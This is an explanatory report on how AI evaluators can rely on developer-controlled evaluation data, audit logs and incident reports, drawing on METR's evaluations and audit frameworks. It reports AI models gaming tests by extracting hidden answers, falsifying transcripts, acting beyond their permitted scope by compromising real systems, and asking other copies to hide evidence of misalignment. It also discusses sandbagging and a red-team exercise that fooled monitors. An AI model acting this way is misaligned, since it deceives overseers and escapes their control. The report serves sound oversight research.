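# Trusting developer-controlled systems for AI evaluation data, audit logs and incident reports

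## What the developer controls during an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The developer, the company that builds the model, runs many of these tests itself. Outside evaluators also run them, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. An evaluator that checks a developer's claims against evidence or a standard is usually called an auditor.

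Most of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. An outside evaluator of these models sends tests to the developer's servers, reads logs that the developer keeps, and learns about failures mostly from reports that the developer writes. Outside evaluation is easier when a developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR carried out with no company involvement. All the listed evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models were partnerships with those companies.

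Developers still largely choose whether to work with outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside assessors under certain conditions, and Illinois will require yearly third-party audits of large developers from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer can walk away if it dislikes an evaluator's terms.

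### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR published the results of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an unusually frank note on the terms of the testing (METR, 2026). This section follows that case and uses others for details it doesn't cover.

The developer's influence begins before testing, when it and the evaluator agree on scope, dates and confidentiality. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the models. Other arrangements give the developer more control. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many assessments called "external" were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to veto bad results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,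 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer with a fixed launch date can shorten testing by handing the model over late.

The evaluator sends its questions through an API (application programming interface), an address on the developer's servers where another program can send text and receive the model's reply. The model stays on those servers. Encryption protects the questions on their way there, but the developer has to decrypt them before the model can read them. The developer can therefore see every question, and when and how often the evaluator sent it. It can also slow the traffic down or close the account. Some developers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store what a customer sends or what the model answers. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether this promise covers outside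 evaluations, or whether anyone could check that the developer keeps it.

Writing the questions gives an evaluator only limited control over an evaluation. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the design never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the party that controls the infrastructure may not be the developer. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's institute built tasks and translated test data while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

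The developer's server supplies the model name attached to each answer. METR received access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and relied on OpenAI to identify which was which. Even the right model can behave differently under different settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions, content filters, tool access and the routing of requests between models among the settings that can change behaviour after a test, or between the test version and the public one. This can happen without bad intent. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, the version supplied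 for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify the final setup.

Each run produces a transcript, which records the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and sometimes its reasoning. An evaluator that runs its own testing software, as METR did, has its own copy of everything that passed through that software, but not of what happened inside the developer's systems. For example, it can see the model's raw reasoning only if the developer shares it, as OpenAI did.

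METR's results show how much an evaluation can depend on the detail in a transcript. METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. An evaluator with only the final scores could not have told these interpretations apart.

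Next the evaluator asks for things it cannot observe through the API, such as logs of how the company's staff use the model and records of incidents. The developer chooses what to search for, what to hand over, and how quickly. Developers sometimes share a lot. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report and shared a draft of an internal review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to embed evaluators in their offices with "employee-like" privileges. An embedded evaluator can ask better questions, but company staff still run the database queries. Kalkar and colleagues are wary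 of embedding because the company still sets the terms, and they report that disputes over publication have already started.

Finally, the developer can control what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR describes an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had a broader legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. An approval step can also delay a report until after the launch it was supposed to inform, even if the developer requests no changes.

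### Why developers keep control

Anyone with a copy of the weights has the product and can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. More limited access can also reveal trade secrets. Evaluators want log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word, because they make results statistically more precise, but Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider can also use them to work out details of the model's size and design. They add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

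Other reasons concern third parties. Logs of real use contain customers' conversations, and privacy law limits who may read them. Export controls may bar some foreign nationals from seeing technical details. A model with its safeguards off could help a criminal, so the developer wants to monitor what testers do with it, but the evaluator wants to keep its test questions private. Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict the mutual privacy problem.

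They also mention more self-serving motives for withholding information. Keeping training data secret makes copyright claims harder to bring, and being vague about model versions would let a company submit a cautious model for testing and sell one that refuses fewer requests.

The developer has good reasons for some of this control, but not all of it. Fear of theft explains why the weights stay on the developer's servers, but not why the developer should be able to keep the test questions. It also doesn't justify vagueness about versions, since an arbitrary serial number would identify a model without revealing how it works. Confidentiality review is easier to justify, and METR calls it very reasonable for a developer to check a draft for accidental leaks. But a review right broad enough to protect a secret also lets the developer block any conclusion that depends on that secret.

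### Five properties an evaluator needs

The developer's systems can be sound in one respect and useless in another, so it is better to assess five properties separately than to ask whether the evaluator can trust the systems overall.

| Property | Meaning | How a system can have it and lack another |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of test data | Only the people meant to see the test questions see them | The developer stores none of the questions, but the model that answers them is not the one customers use: no identity |
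| Identity of the tested model | The model that answered is the one the developer named, and the evaluator knows how it relates to the one in use | The right model answers, and the developer keeps a copy of every question: no confidentiality |
| Integrity of records | Nobody has altered a record since its creation | Forty incident reports are exactly as their writers left them, but staff never filed the forty-first: no completeness |
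| Completeness of records | Nothing relevant is missing from the set | The developer hands over every transcript from the week in question, one of which an employee has edited: no integrity |
| Freedom to report | The evaluator can publish its conclusions without the developer's permission | An evaluator tests a public model and may publish anything it likes, but sees none of the company's incident files: no completeness |

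Integrity is the easiest property to support with technical tools. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in a thousand-page transcript produces a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash as the original.

A developer can send an evaluator the hash of a transcript on the day of the test and the transcript itself three months later. The evaluator then hashes the transcript and compares the two hashes. If they match, the transcript has not changed since the developer sent the first hash. Sending the hash early reveals nothing about the transcript's contents. But this works only if someone outside the developer holds the hash, because anyone who can edit both the transcript and the only stored hash can compute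 a new hash after the edit. A match also does not show that the transcript was accurate in the first place.

### Four sources of failure

A company may deceive evaluators on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues draw an analogy with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise official emissions tests, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. They think an AI developer could use simpler methods, since it usually knows when a test is happening and has the model on its own machines. They cite no AI developer that has done this, but the analogy shows the most serious deception a safeguard might have to withstand. Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing. Only the highest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence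 an audit provides, is meant to rule out major deception.

A single insider can do much of the same damage without the company's knowledge. An engineer with administrator rights could delete an embarrassing run, or pass an evaluator's questions to colleagues who assemble training data. OpenAI lists an insider-risk programme among its protections for model weights and customer data. Such programmes exist to catch people who steal from the company, but the company has less reason to look for an employee who secretly alters records in its favour.

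Honest errors are easier to document, perhaps because companies are more willing to publish them. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its published scores for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Until then, even a perfectly preserved record of the scores would have been inaccurate.

The remaining source is the AI under test. Many evaluations now involve agents, which are models that run commands and use software to finish a task, and an agent with access to a computer may be able to interfere with the record of its own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Running the test on the evaluator's own machines does not eliminate the risk of interference by the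 agent. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began in July 2026, although the institute's practice networks were meant to contain such activity. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

An honest developer can hold false records, so an evaluator who trusts the company's honesty can't assume its records are accurate. Suppose the company gives the evaluator a written assurance that no agent left its test environment in May. The executive who signs it believes the safety team, and the safety team has read the logs, which contain only what the logging software recorded at the time. If an agent disguised a command, or an engineer switched off a monitor by mistake, the assurance could be false even though nobody lied.

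The remedy also depends on the failure. A hash that the evaluator stored in May would reveal that an insider had edited the log in June. It would not reveal that an agent had faked a command before the software logged it, because the hash would be computed from the false entry.

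## Relying on the developer's word

Vendor trust means relying on the developer's contracts, policies and statements without a technical way to check them. An evaluator does this when it sends questions to the developer's servers, accepts the developer's label for the model that answers, and reads the incident files the developer chose to send. The evaluator can still look for reasons to believe the developer, such as a contract, a signed answer, a security certificate, or what the developer would lose if caught lying. These reasons differ in which of the five properties they help with.

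| Part of vendor trust | Properties it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Completeness, indirectly, because a developer shares more with people who must keep it secret | Usually protects the developer's secrets, not the evaluator's questions, and may limit freedom to report |
| Contract terms | Any of the five, if the developer agrees to a clause on it | The evaluator often cannot see a breach |
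| Written assurance | Identity, integrity and completeness | Depends on what the person signing knows |
| Security certification | Confidentiality and integrity, against outsiders and careless staff | Does not restrain people whom the company has authorised |
| Reputation | All five, weakly | Matters only if someone may find out |
| Legal liability | All five, where a law or contract creates a duty | A claim needs evidence, which the developer usually holds |

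A non-disclosure agreement can place demanding obligations on an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures don't stop the developer from keeping METR's questions. To prevent that, the evaluator needs a promise from the developer, such as zero data retention.

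A contract can contain such a promise, along with a duty to preserve logs or a right to publish. But Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations usually take place under one-off, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. A reader of the results therefore can't tell what the developer agreed to. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, lists possible publication terms ranging from free publication after the model's release to keeping the findings inside the company. In one option between these, the company writes its own summary of the evaluator's findings.

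A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside assessor has examined how a company controls access to its systems. This is useful evidence that the company guards against theft and carelessness. But a manager could still give the training team permission to read an evaluator's questions without breaking any access rule.

Written assurances matter most in AI evaluation because they cover facts that outside tests cannot check, such as how the developer trained the model. They also record who made a claim and when, so later discoveries can contradict the claim. METR's work with OpenAI is the best-documented example.

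### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5's reasoning model for three weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises the results. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage their work, or carry out "rogue replication" (getting and keeping the resources to run without human control). METR expected these conclusions to hold for somewhat more capable models.

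Test scores supported these conclusions only in part. The model's time horizon was about two and a quarter hours, which METR considered far too short for any of the three dangers. But a low score is reassuring only if the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. METR ran an automated monitor over the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves and found that the model sometimes realised it was in a test, and once correctly named the METR task it was working on.

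The reasoning itself might also have been misleading. If OpenAI had penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions, the model could have learned to leave them out. METR had no view of the training, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist. The published summary sets three assumptions that METR needed beside OpenAI's answers:

- Training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
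- The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier ones. OpenAI answered that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI answered that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

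The conclusion about misleading researchers depended most directly on these answers. METR admitted that its tests included no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging. It argued that faking the results undetected would have required an unlikely jump in ability, and it relied partly on OpenAI's information to rule out such a jump. The other two conclusions also depended on the answers, because a hidden ability would have undermined the time horizon. METR said the information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations, and its *Progress Report* (2025) lists the checklist as a methodological advance.

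OpenAI's answers contain several qualifications: "direct" pressure, "known" evidence, no "particular" reason. These are reasonable, since nobody can honestly vouch for what they don't know. They also mean that OpenAI was describing what its staff knew about the model, which may differ from what is true of it. The exact wording would help a reader judge how much the qualifications exclude, but METR did not publish it. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that METR had redacted details and specific language from the checklist, and that this did not affect its conclusions.

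METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and added a question about whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence, safety or security inside OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said it had not independently verified any of the answers and had assumed they were true.

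The schedule would have made verification difficult anyway. METR sent the questions on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally run the tests again. On 14 November it sent OpenAI a draft report. The published summary of one answer refers to GPT-5's reasoning instead of the tested model's. This is probably a copying mistake, but a reader who has only the summary can't be sure.

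METR did not even summarise some of the evidence. It assumed that OpenAI's models would not exceed a time horizon of 20 hours in the following six months. Its own extrapolation, which it explained in full, gave a worst case of about 13 and a half hours. For the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, METR wrote in its table only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

### The questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol

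By June 2026, METR had developed a new questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies' models and their internal use of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of the information METR gathered. The companies described how they monitored their agents. They gave METR enough detail about their models' architecture for it to conclude that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. They also said that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire's key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol.

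METR's own tests had produced no robust time horizon, so its conclusion about capability relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. It did not believe that the model would allow fully automated AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

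OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, found incidents of cheating and concealment, and told METR about them. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's reasoning.

This inference is sensible, but it relies on the company's selection of incidents. A company that reported ten incidents and withheld an eleventh would make the same good impression. METR was also worried about the model. Some of the reported incidents involved attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it might become more concerned if later models produced far fewer incidents, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's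 internal systems, which METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on these non-public answers. A reassuring answer could therefore make METR's public assessment more confident, while OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the implications of an alarming one. There is no evidence that OpenAI used this right, and METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But readers who see only the published conclusions can't know how an alarming answer would have affected those conclusions.

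### Sincere answers that turn out to be false

In 2025, METR asked, among other things, whether OpenAI's training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally done something close to this with more recent models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. If the grader can read the chain of thought and gives a lower score when the model admits to a bad intention, the model may learn to stop admitting it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader with access to the reasoning had scored about 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the mistake only after it built a system to search for such errors.

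Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. Before these mistakes were discovered, an honest manager at either company could have signed a false statement about the affected models. Four companies told METR that they had not *intentionally* trained reasoning to look legible, and that statement could remain true throughout such an accident. The discoveries don't show that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 were wrong.

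OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident had probably done little damage. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, saw an early draft of the findings. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The review also finds that the strength of OpenAI's case depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The case is very reasonable if the reader assumes that the missing details favour OpenAI, somewhat weaker if the reader ignores every claim that OpenAI left unsupported, and not convincing at all if the reader assumes that OpenAI reported selectively in order to persuade.

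All three readers have the same facts. Some of the difference in their conclusions comes from information that OpenAI considers commercially sensitive, especially the total amount of reinforcement learning, which determines whether 1.5% is a little or a lot. OpenAI responded to criticism and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. An evaluator can show readers how much its conclusion depends on the developer's word by reporting how that conclusion would change under the least trusting assumption.

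Incident records can mislead in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. If an evaluator had asked Anthropic about such incidents in June, it might honestly have answered that it knew of none.

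An evaluator should therefore ask what the developer searched as well as what it knows. "We know of no incidents" may mean only that nobody looked. "We reviewed all 141,000 runs from these months, using this method, and found none" is stronger, because an auditor could later repeat the work on a sample. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's broader admission that the errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation reflected a level of rigour too low for more capable future models.

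### Four levels of reliance

Audits rely on the developer to varying degrees, and the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 can be read as a scale of that reliance.

| Level | Taken on trust | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements, largely at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests expose; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
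| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon |
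| AAL-4, very high | That no one has an entirely new evasion technique and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Evasion methods unknown to the system's designers; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if significant investment began soon |

The cost figures are loose estimates, which the paper gives with "very high uncertainty".

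An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of it through an API, interviews key staff and reads a limited set of internal documents. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol broadly fits this description. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a conclusion gives little information about the rest of the company and goes out of date quickly.

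The main change at AAL-2 is that the auditor bases its conclusions mostly on what it has seen directly, using the company's documents as a guide. Over months at the company, it reruns a sample of internal tests, inspects training logs and records of past incidents, and interviews people in several departments to compare the written policy with what they do. It also checks that the audited model is the one in use.

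AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand much more. At AAL-3, several auditors work with the company over years, with authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, independent teams and technical records that would expose tampering. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

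The first two levels look mainly for error and are not designed to catch deliberate deception. A clean AAL-2 audit is good evidence that a company is not careless, but much weaker evidence that it is not lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every leading company met that goal, the public would still be relying on those companies' honesty.

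During METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. More reassuringly, the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and planning. Testing the monitors established both points with more confidence than a written description from the company could have.

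### The case for taking the developer's word

Supporters can make a reasonable case for trusting developers, based on four premises: lying would hurt the developer, its staff would expose a lie, evaluators get more access by cooperating than by confronting it, and stronger checks are not ready.

A company caught lying could lose customers, face lawsuits and find that no respected evaluator will work with it again. A specific written answer increases the risk, because it is harder to explain away than a vague policy. But these consequences deter lying only in proportion to the chance of discovery. Suppose an honest answer would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, and exposure of a lie would cost $500 million. A company that cares only about money would expect to gain from lying whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. That chance may be small if nobody outside the company can check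 the answer.

Other industries show that a valuable reputation is not enough to make a company trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where outside auditors failed, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Penalties for lying also don't prevent honest mistakes. For a time, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't know they had trained on their models' reasoning.

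The premise that staff would talk is more plausible for some secrets than for others. Hundreds of people may know that a company has trained a large new model, but very few may know that someone left an incident out of a file. Employees also need a safe place to report what they know. Brundage and colleagues draw the lesson from aviation that safety reporting works when it is structurally independent and protects people from retaliation. They include protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers among the safeguards that the highest assurance levels require. An evaluator who counts on staff to talk should first check that such protections exist.

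The argument from cooperation has the best evidence behind it. Companies gave METR access that it could not have forced them to give, since in most places no law entitles it to any. Cooperating with a company also does not always make an evaluator agree with it. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR accepted the company's presentation of the evidence but argued that the company had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

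But cooperation has drawbacks, which METR has described with unusual candour. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices is scandalous, but they all favoured the companies.

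METR also let any participant leave the project silently before approving the release of its non-public information. This probably made it easier for companies to join, but a company could also have seen where the assessment was heading and withdrawn without readers knowing. The four companies in the report all stayed, but readers can infer nothing about a company that is missing from it.

Evaluators also have options besides cooperation and confrontation. Financial auditors work closely with their clients, but under professional standards they qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. With a fixed rule like this, evaluators would not have to weigh each objection against their relationship with the developer.

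It is largely true that complete systems for stronger checks are not ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. But many individual checks are available much sooner. An auditor can rerun a sample of the company's tests, pick log entries at random instead of accepting the company's selection, and compare internal documents with public ones. An evaluator can also ask for the hash of a transcript on the day of the test, which takes almost no effort. Where no check exists, the evaluator should make a weaker claim. METR did this in November 2025 when it labelled OpenAI's answers as unverified assumptions, so that readers could decide how much to rely on them.

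Together, the four premises justify using the developer's word as a source of information, especially about matters no outsider can observe, but not treating it as equal to evidence the evaluator collected.

### What a clean record is worth

The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose an evaluator asks a developer for its incident records and finds nothing serious. Let *p* be the probability, before the evaluator looks, that a serious problem exists. Let *r* be the chance that an honest record would reveal the problem, and *c* the chance that the developer would conceal it. Assume that there are no false alarms, so a developer without the problem always has a clean record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

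P(problem, given a clean record) = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*), where *m* = 1 − *r* × (1 − *c*)

Here *m* is the chance that an existing problem is missing from the record. The problem appears only if the developer doesn't conceal it and the record-keeping captures it.

Suppose *p* is 20% and *r* is 90%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real developer. Among 1,000 developers in this position, 200 would have the problem and 800 would not.

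| Chance that the developer would conceal a problem | Developers with the problem and a clean record | All developers with a clean record | Probability of a problem after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 110 | 910 | 12% |
| 90% | 182 | 982 | 18.5% |

If concealment is impossible, the clean record reduces the probability of a problem from 20% to 2.4%. If the developer would conceal a problem nine times in ten, the same record reduces it only to 18.5%. To bring the probability below 5%, the evaluator would have to believe that the chance of concealment is less than about 12%.

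Better record-keeping helps much less if the developer is likely to conceal problems. Suppose the developer improves its logs so that an honest record would reveal a problem 99% of the time instead of 90%. The probability of a problem after a clean record then falls from 2.4% to about 0.25% if there is no concealment, but only from 12% to 11% if there is a 50% chance of concealment.

Ignorance has the same effect as concealment in this calculation. A completely honest developer whose records would reveal a problem only 45% of the time also leaves the evaluator at 12%. So even an evaluator who is sure of the developer's good faith needs evidence about how well the developer searched.

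A fairly weak independent test can be more useful than a much better record. In the earlier example, the developer would conceal a problem nine times in ten. If the evaluator runs its own test, which catches half of all such problems, and also finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls from 18.5% to about 10%. This assumes the test is as likely to catch a concealed problem as any other, which may not be true if the developer can see the questions in advance.

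## Keeping test questions and methods private from the developer

An independent test can make up for weak records, but only if the developer has not prepared for it. That is hard to guarantee when the evaluator has to send the test to the developer's servers. This difficulty is one half of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

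### The problem in set notation

Label the developer *m* and the evaluator *e*. Each of them knows a set of things, Iₘ and Iₑ. Within its own set each has a private part, Pₘ or Pₑ, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of requirements: Rₑ is what the evaluator needs from the developer, and Rₘ is what the developer needs from the evaluator. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ∅ is the empty set. Two conflicts are possible:

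- Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅: the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to keep private.
- Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅: the developer needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private.

Either conflict alone is a privacy problem, and both together are a mutual privacy problem. The paper's formulas are correct, but its explanation of the first formula swaps the two parties.

| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
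|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and other internals; architecture; training methods and data; details of model versions; how the model samples its answers; how the safeguards work | Assurance that testers stay within agreed limits and store confidential material safely |
| Evaluator | Test questions and answers; methods and scoring rules | The exact version under test; a version without safeguards; log-probabilities; sometimes training data, architecture or internals |

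The second conflict is easier to remove than the first. An evaluator that wants to check whether its questions appeared in the training data needs some access to that data. But the developer usually has no use for the test questions, and reads prompts because that is a convenient way to check that the testers are behaving. If it could get this assurance another way, the second conflict would disappear without either side giving anything up.

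Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Secure hardware might eventually do a similar job. But Bucknall and colleagues find that most technical proposals for private auditing protect only the developer, and one requires the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

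Evaluators have another reason to keep their questions secret when they test for dangerous abilities. A good set of questions about cyberattacks may contain information that would help an attacker, so leaking the questions could do harm even if no developer trained on them.

### How a private test can leak

A test can leak through an ordinary API without anyone acting in bad faith, because the developer's server usually stores a copy of each question. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. Some other data, such as uploaded files and tests set up with OpenAI's own evaluation tool, stays on its servers until the customer deletes it.

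Automated filters scan the prompts for signs of misuse, and company staff may read what the filters flag. This is a particular problem for safety evaluations, because the most sensitive questions are also the ones staff are most likely to read. For example, a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack consists largely of requests for such help.

From there, the test questions can reach the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, and a deliberate breach would be serious. An accident is easier to imagine, since both companies have accidentally let training graders see model reasoning that the companies meant to keep out of grading. The terms also vary between products and over time. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older policy page, let the company train models for its trust and safety team on flagged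 conversations from its consumer and trial products.

A developer's staff can also use a test without training on its questions. An engineer who sees that the model fails at a certain kind of puzzle can commission a thousand similar ones to train it on. A developer can even tune a model to the test using only the scores, by submitting ten versions and releasing the one that does best. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback. It also turns off web search during its tests, because a model could leak a private question by searching for it.

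### Training on the answers and knowing what is measured

These leaks have different effects, depending on whether the developer learns the answers or only what the test measures.

Leaked answers inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 30% of problems of a certain kind, and a test contains 120 of them. If the model has memorised 24 of the questions and their answers from its training data, it will get those 24 right and about 29 of the remaining 96. Its score will be 44%, although its ability has not changed. New questions of the same kind would expose the leak, because the model would score only about 30% on them.

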